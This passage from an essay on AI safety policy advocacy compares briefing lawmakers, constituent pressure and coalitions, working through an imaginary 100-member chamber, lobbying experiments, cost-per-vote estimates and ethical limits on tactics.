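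The export clause is some evidence that steering is possible, since few people angry about their electricity bills would have asked for it. Explanation may have helped, because Sanders had met Soares and Yudkowsky at MIRI's offices in February. But a sponsor can put almost anything into a bill that isn't close to passing. The clause would be much stronger evidence if it survived a committee that had to make concessions to get the bill through.

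## How to choose between explaining, pressing and allying

The advocate in Washington still has one free month, which she could spend on briefings, on a campaign against a hostile lawmaker or on another group's bill. The best choice depends on which decision she wants to change and who is blocking the change. She can choose in five steps.

1. Name the decision. "Congress takes AI seriously" is too vague to plan for. "The committee approves mandatory testing by next July" tells her who has to act and when.
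2. Find the pivotal audience, the people whose change of position would change that decision.
3. Diagnose why they haven't acted. They may never have heard the case, they may accept it but have something to lose, or they may have considered it and disagreed.
4. Pick the tool that answers that cause. People who haven't heard the case need an explanation, and people who doubt it need a demonstration. Someone with something to lose needs pressure in the other direction, or allies who make a yes vote cheaper.
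5. Decide in advance which result, by which date, would make her switch tools.

The most important person to persuade may be one whom others copy. In the Niskanen Center's podcast episode *Policymakers Follow Informed Expertise* (2022), the political scientist Christian Fong says that most votes in Congress are on technical questions where a member's ideology is little help. He studied members who joined a committee partway through a session. After they joined, colleagues who often cosponsored their bills voted with them about four more times over the session, although they already agreed 73% of the time. An advocate who has time for only one meeting should probably meet the member whom the others will ask for advice.

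The other guest, Adam Zelizer, describes a bill in one southern state to help students training as military officers, who had to take extra classes and so ran out of scholarship money before they graduated. The bill should have been popular, but it died because the state didn't have about half a million dollars to spare, and no briefing could have fixed that. An advocate can test for this kind of obstacle by asking a lawmaker whether he would vote for her bill if it cost nothing and nobody he cared about opposed it. If he says yes, she doesn't need to keep explaining the risk to him.

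### A chamber of 100 members

Suppose a bill would make companies show that a powerful AI system is safe before they run it, and it needs 51 votes in a chamber of 100. Fifteen members support it. Forty-five know almost nothing about the subject. Twenty-five understand the danger but worry about donors, party leaders or a data centre in their district, and the last 15 are fixed opponents. If briefings win a share b of the uninformed members, and pressure or alliances win a share p of the 25, the bill gets

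15 + 45b + 25p votes.

These numbers are all invented except one value of b. ControlAI got signatures from 48.5% of the uncommitted British politicians it met.

| Share of the 45 who vote yes after a briefing | Votes from briefings | Total with the 15 supporters | Still needed from the 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2 | 17 | 34, which is impossible |
| 24% | 11 | 26 | 25 |
| 48.5% | 22 | 37 | 14 |
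| 80% | 36 | 51 | 0 |

At ControlAI's rate, explanation brings the bill to 37 votes, and advocates would still need to win 14 of the 25 some other way. At a rate of 80%, explanation is enough to pass the bill. Pressure and alliances can't pass it alone if they work only on the 25, because winning all of them would bring the bill from 15 votes to only 40.

An expected total of 51 isn't a safe majority, though. If each of the 45 members decides independently and has an 80% chance of voting yes, the bill has slightly less than a 60% chance of passing. Three guaranteed votes from the 25 members under pressure would raise that to about 90%, so even an advocate whose briefings go extremely well should work on a few of them.

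She can ignore the 15 fixed opponents unless one of them can veto the bill or keep it from a vote. In *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, Segerie likewise advises making the most stubborn sceptics' claims less credible to the people watching, rather than trying to convert the sceptics themselves. Luc Julia, a prominent French sceptic, never changed his mind, but a YouTuber's viral video showed that several of his claims were false.

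The advocate in this chamber can also set a rule for when to change tactics. At ControlAI's 48.5% success rate, 20 briefings should win her about ten new supporters. The chance of winning five or fewer at that rate is only about 3%, so if that happens, she should assume that her briefings work less well than ControlAI's and change the messenger or the tool. If she wins 16 or more, explanation may be nearly enough. If she wins between 6 and 15, she needs to combine explanation with pressure or a coalition.

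### How well briefings and phone calls work on legislators

Experiments in American state legislatures suggest that 48.5% is much too high for any commitment greater than a signature. Zelizer worked as an unpaid intern for a group of legislators interested in veterans' affairs. He gave about 75 legislators a one-page report on each of four randomly chosen bills and discussed them for about 15 minutes. It took roughly 20 briefings to win one extra cosponsor for a bill. That is a success rate of about 5%, and in the 5% row of the table the AI bill fails even if all 25 members under pressure support it.

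The comparison is a little unfair, because many legislators vote for bills they never cosponsor. For every five legislators convinced by a briefing, about three more followed a colleague who shared their office. But these were uncontroversial bills to help veterans, and Zelizer expects much less copying on contested subjects.

Who gives the briefing also matters. In *The Limits of Lobbying*, Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023) had a disabled veteran who campaigned on veterans' issues and a member of the legislature's staff give the same information to different legislators, chosen at random. The staff member raised support for the bills by about four percentage points, and the campaigner didn't raise it. Three more experiments, in which lobbyists for colleges wrote to legislators in another state, also found no effect. Only 24 legislators were due to meet the campaigner, so the first experiment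 could have missed a small effect, and none of the four tested a relationship built over years. Still, AI safety groups, which send campaigners, might do better to spend some of their time informing the neutral researchers and committee staff whom legislators already trust.

Phone calls from constituents have worked better. In 2011, supporters of an anti-bullying bill in Michigan let researchers choose at random which legislators would hear from voters. *Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote* (Bergan, 2015) reports that legislators assigned to get calls were 11 to 12 percentage points more likely to vote for the bill. Aiming for 65 calls worked no better than aiming for 22.

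An effect of 12 points on the 25 members under pressure would produce only three of the 14 votes needed. The effect would probably be smaller for AI, since Bergan expects calls to matter less when an issue is well known and the parties have taken sides. The other 11 votes would have to come from something stronger, such as a party leader's support or a bill that also gives the members something they want. For example, a requirement to protect children from chatbots might give several of them a reason to defy a donor. Public opinion could also help. Transformer cites an NBC News poll in which voters viewed AI less favorably, on balance, than ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency.

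### Signatures that don't become votes

If 48.5% of the uninformed members sign a statement but only half of the signatories vote for the bill, briefings produce 11 votes instead of 22. The advocate then needs every one of the 25.

In Britain, at most about a quarter of the MPs who had signed ControlAI's statement backed the shutdown amendment, while perhaps three-quarters of its Westminster supporters signed the later letter asking for a ban. If a quarter of the signatories vote for the bill, it gets about 45 votes even if all 25 of the others support it. If three-quarters do, it needs 20 of those 25. An advocate who relies only on signatures could therefore believe the bill is 14 votes short when it has no chance of passing.

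To find out before the vote, she could ask each signatory to do something that takes a little more commitment than signing, such as asking a minister a question in public, and count how many do it.

### A hostile committee chair

Now suppose that one of the 15 fixed opponents chairs the committee that decides whether the bill reaches the floor. Briefings have gone well, and the bill would have a 90% chance of passing if it got a vote, but the chair has only a 10% chance of allowing one. The bill's overall chance is therefore 9%. Making the bill certain to pass a vote would raise that to 10%, while raising the chance of a vote to 40% would raise it to 36%. The next month's work should go into getting the chair to allow a vote, or finding a way around him.

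Another briefing is unlikely to help with a committee chair who has heard the case and is still blocking the bill. His party's leaders could press him if they want the bill, and he might let it through in exchange for progress on a bill of his own. The sponsors could also attach their measure to a bill in a friendlier committee. A campaign in his district makes sense if he could lose his seat or fears that he could, but otherwise it may only annoy him.

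Some legislatures let members overrule a chair. In the US House of Representatives, a majority can force a vote by signing a petition. But signing defies the leadership more openly than voting yes does. If one in five of the bill's supporters in the imaginary chamber refused to sign, the advocate would need 64 supporters to get 51 signatures. She would have to look for the other 13 among the members she had thought she could do without.

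### Comparing costs

When two tools could both work, the advocate can compare them by estimating

(V − H) ÷ C,

where V is the number of votes a tool should win, H is the number it should lose through damaged trust, now or in later campaigns, and C is its cost in money or staff time.

Briefings take a lot of time. ControlAI's *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* describes more than 150 meetings that one person held in the British Parliament in about 18 months, or roughly eight a month. At that pace, one person could meet all 45 uninformed members in under six months. If 48.5% of them signed and half of those voted yes, the briefer would gain about two votes a month. If the briefer costs $10,000 a month, each vote would cost about $5,000.

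Calls to the 25 members under pressure would cost about the same per vote. The figures in *Writing Your Representatives*, which estimates what it takes to change a legislature's decision, work out at about $26 per message, much of it the value of volunteers' time. Twenty-two messages to each of the 25 would cost around $14,000 and win three votes if they worked as well as the calls in Michigan. More calls wouldn't win a fourth vote at that price, because extra calls in Michigan achieved nothing. Most tools are likely to cost more per vote as advocates use up the easy votes.

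The harm a tactic does can change which tactic works better. Suppose attack advertisements against some of the 25 win six votes but offend ten of the uninformed members, who then refuse to be briefed. About five of those ten would have voted yes, so the advertisements gain only about one vote overall. The harm can also last for years. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required some safety reporting without needing any Republican votes. Trump revoked it when he returned to office, and some Republicans probably came to see AI safety as a Democratic cause.

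### What it costs to persuade a voter

A campaign can try to persuade legislators' voters instead of approaching the legislators themselves. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, estimate that video advertisements cost about $100 per persuaded voter. In their survey experiment, a video about tuition fees for illegal immigrants raised support for the policy by about five percentage points, measured five weeks later. Survey participants have to watch the video, whereas most people ignore advertisements, so Chen and colleagues asked 12 experts how much of the effect would remain in the real world and used the lowest answer, 1%. At that rate, it takes 2,000 views to persuade one person, which costs $100 at $50 per 1,000 views.

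The experts' median answer was 14%, which would lower the cost to about $7. The highest was 60%, which would lower it to $1.70. The price of the advertisements is also uncertain, since Google's figures ranged from $2.70 to $8.10 per 1,000 views.

The true cost could equally be far above $100. If campaigning in general elections persuades almost nobody, as Kalla and Broockman found, even a huge budget may win hardly any votes. Kalla and Broockman (2017) describe an exception, a US Senate race in which canvassers won 9.3 votes per 100 conversations by carefully choosing whom to talk to. Advocates should therefore test a message on a small group before paying to show it to everyone.

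| What the money buys | Estimate | How far it could be out |
|---|---|---|
| One person who supports a policy five weeks after seeing an advertisement | $100 | $1.70 if 60% of the survey effect survives, and no limit if none does |
| The same, after a conversation with an AI chatbot | $48–$74 | $340–$530 if only 14% of the survey effect survives |
| One changed decision in Michigan's legislature, through constituents' messages | $440,000 | $31,000 to $3.8 million |
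| The same in California | $3.1 million | $220,000 to $27 million |
| The same in Congress | $58 million | $4 million to $500 million |

The chatbots may not be better value than the advertisements, because Chen and colleagues assumed that none of the effect measured in their survey would be lost. The chatbots are also hard to use on a large scale. More than 8,000 people saw one advertisement offering a dollar for a conversation, and 73 had more than a very brief exchange.

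The estimates for legislatures rest on two experiments, each about one bill in one state. *Writing Your Representatives* scales their results up to Congress by population, then doubles the figure because Congress gets more attention. It warns that nobody can simply spend $58 million on messages and get a law. The estimate is better suited to small campaigns, such as one of 19,000 messages, which might have about a 1% chance of changing the outcome of a vote.

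An advocate also can't use the cost of changing a voter's opinion on one policy to calculate the cost of defeating a legislator. Suppose a member won by 5,000 votes, so that moving 2,501 of her voters to her opponent would defeat her. Changing that many people's opinions on an AI policy would cost about $250,000 at $100 each, or about $18,000 at $7, but many of them would still vote for the party they like. The money spent on AI in the 2026 elections also gives little reason to trust the lower price.

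### Whether explanation has to come first

Alfour wants AI policy organisations to leave practical compromises until all the politicians know about the risk. This makes sense in the imaginary chamber, where the bill's sponsors can't know how many votes they lack until someone has briefed the 45 uninformed members. If they weaken the bill to please the 25, and 36 of the 45 then turn out to like the original, the concession was unnecessary. Briefing members first also reduces the harm from later pressure, because an attack advertisement can't make a member refuse a meeting that has already happened.

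The main argument against waiting is lack of time. Even a popular bill is likely to need six to nine months in Congress. An agency then has to hire staff, write detailed rules and give companies time to comply, so two and a half years from start to finish would be quick. If briefings take one year and building a public movement takes three, doing everything in sequence takes six and a half years. Briefing lawmakers while building the movement shortens that to five and a half, which is the only one of the two plans fast enough if superintelligence is six years away. If it is three years away, both plans are too slow, and advocates should concentrate on decisions that don't need a new law, such as agreements between companies.

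Segerie treats changing policymakers' beliefs and making inaction politically damaging as mostly separate problems, so different organisations can work on them at once. A group that needs invitations to technical meetings can leave the protests to others. He also thinks advocates have to prepare before a crisis. Borrowing from Holly Elmore, he writes that an incident changes someone's mind only if they already believe such an event would show that AI is dangerous, recognise it quickly when it happens and see an obvious next step. When Anthropic's Mythos model drew officials' attention to hacking, his organisation tried to get them to consider the larger risks, but he says it made mistakes and was too slow.

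Alfour's order makes most sense when applied to each lawmaker separately. The advocate should explain the danger to a member before pressing him, because he may not need pressure. But the 25 already understand the danger, so she can start pressing them today while a colleague explains it to the 45. Bargaining over the central parts of the bill can usually wait longer. When somebody else brings a deal to a vote, as the drafters of the House bill on state AI laws hoped to do in 2026, she has to respond with whatever support she has.

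### Limits that no calculation should override

Advocates shouldn't deceive people, break the law, or use or threaten violence, however many votes it might win. Treating these acts as large values of H would be a mistake, because someone who believes eight billion lives are at stake can justify almost any lie by assuming it has a tiny chance of saving them.

The rule on honesty is harder to apply when advocates leave a concern out. Segerie describes a joint submission that about ten organisations made to an international consultation. Most of them had called for limits on dangerous AI, but the submission named no specific risk because they feared officials would stop reading. CeSIA hesitated for two weeks, then declined to sign and sent its own version. The other organisations weren't lying, and Segerie calls their choice defensible. They would have deceived officials if they had denied their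 main worry when asked. CeSIA's choice was still better, because officials can't weigh a risk they haven't been told about.

The law forbids some tactics that work. Camp and colleagues cite an experiment in which lobbyists changed legislators' positions by taking their staff to dinner, but not by talking to them in the capitol. Advocates can't use this tactic where ethics rules forbid it. US charities also can't campaign for candidates. Blocking a road is illegal too, although some peaceful protesters would accept arrest for it.

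### A backbencher, a company and a president

For a British ban on superintelligence, the government is the audience that matters most, and backbenchers matter mainly because enough of them can make it awkward for the government to refuse. Backbenchers who haven't heard the case need a briefing, preferably from someone they trust. *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Luciana Berger, a former Labour MP who now sits in the Lords, is leading ControlAI's parliamentary campaign. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* lists Viscount Camrose, a former minister for AI, among its supporters.

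MPs who have signed and then gone quiet may need a specific task, letters from constituents, or enough colleagues willing to rebel with them. ControlAI could decide now that if fewer than, say, 20 of the MPs who signed defy their party in a recorded vote within a year, it will move staff from collecting signatures to lobbying ministers and their advisers.

Another case is an AI company that opposes binding limits on its most profitable models. The people who could change its position are the chief executive, the board and perhaps a few dozen researchers whom the company can't easily replace. If the executives already accept the danger and fear losing to a rival, the advocate can ask them to support a law that binds the rival too, or at least to stop lobbying against it.

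Employees can also make it harder for a company to refuse. Segerie suggests that they sign statements, object on the record when the company weakens a safety promise, or resign publicly. He thinks this is very valuable, partly because chief executives have good access to heads of state. American companies must report their lobbying every quarter. If a company praises safety in public while two more quarterly reports show it lobbying against the bill, the advocate should spend less time on its executives and more on legislators.

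A president can sign a law, veto it or negotiate with other governments, so he is pivotal to nearly everything at the federal level. In the imaginary chamber, overriding his veto would take 67 votes, which the sponsors couldn't get if briefings persuaded 48.5% of the uninformed members. If briefings persuaded 80%, the sponsors would still need 16 of the 25 members under pressure.

President Trump's fear of losing to China and his dislike of regulation seem to be bigger obstacles than ignorance. Few advocates will meet him, so they should explain the risks to the advisers who shape his views, especially those who deal with security and China. Pressure is more likely to work if it comes from his own supporters, some of whom have already asked him for mandatory testing. If by the summer of 2027 the standards under his accord with the AI companies are still voluntary and he still opposes any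 legal requirement, advocates should put more of their effort into the states and into finding Republican votes to override a veto.
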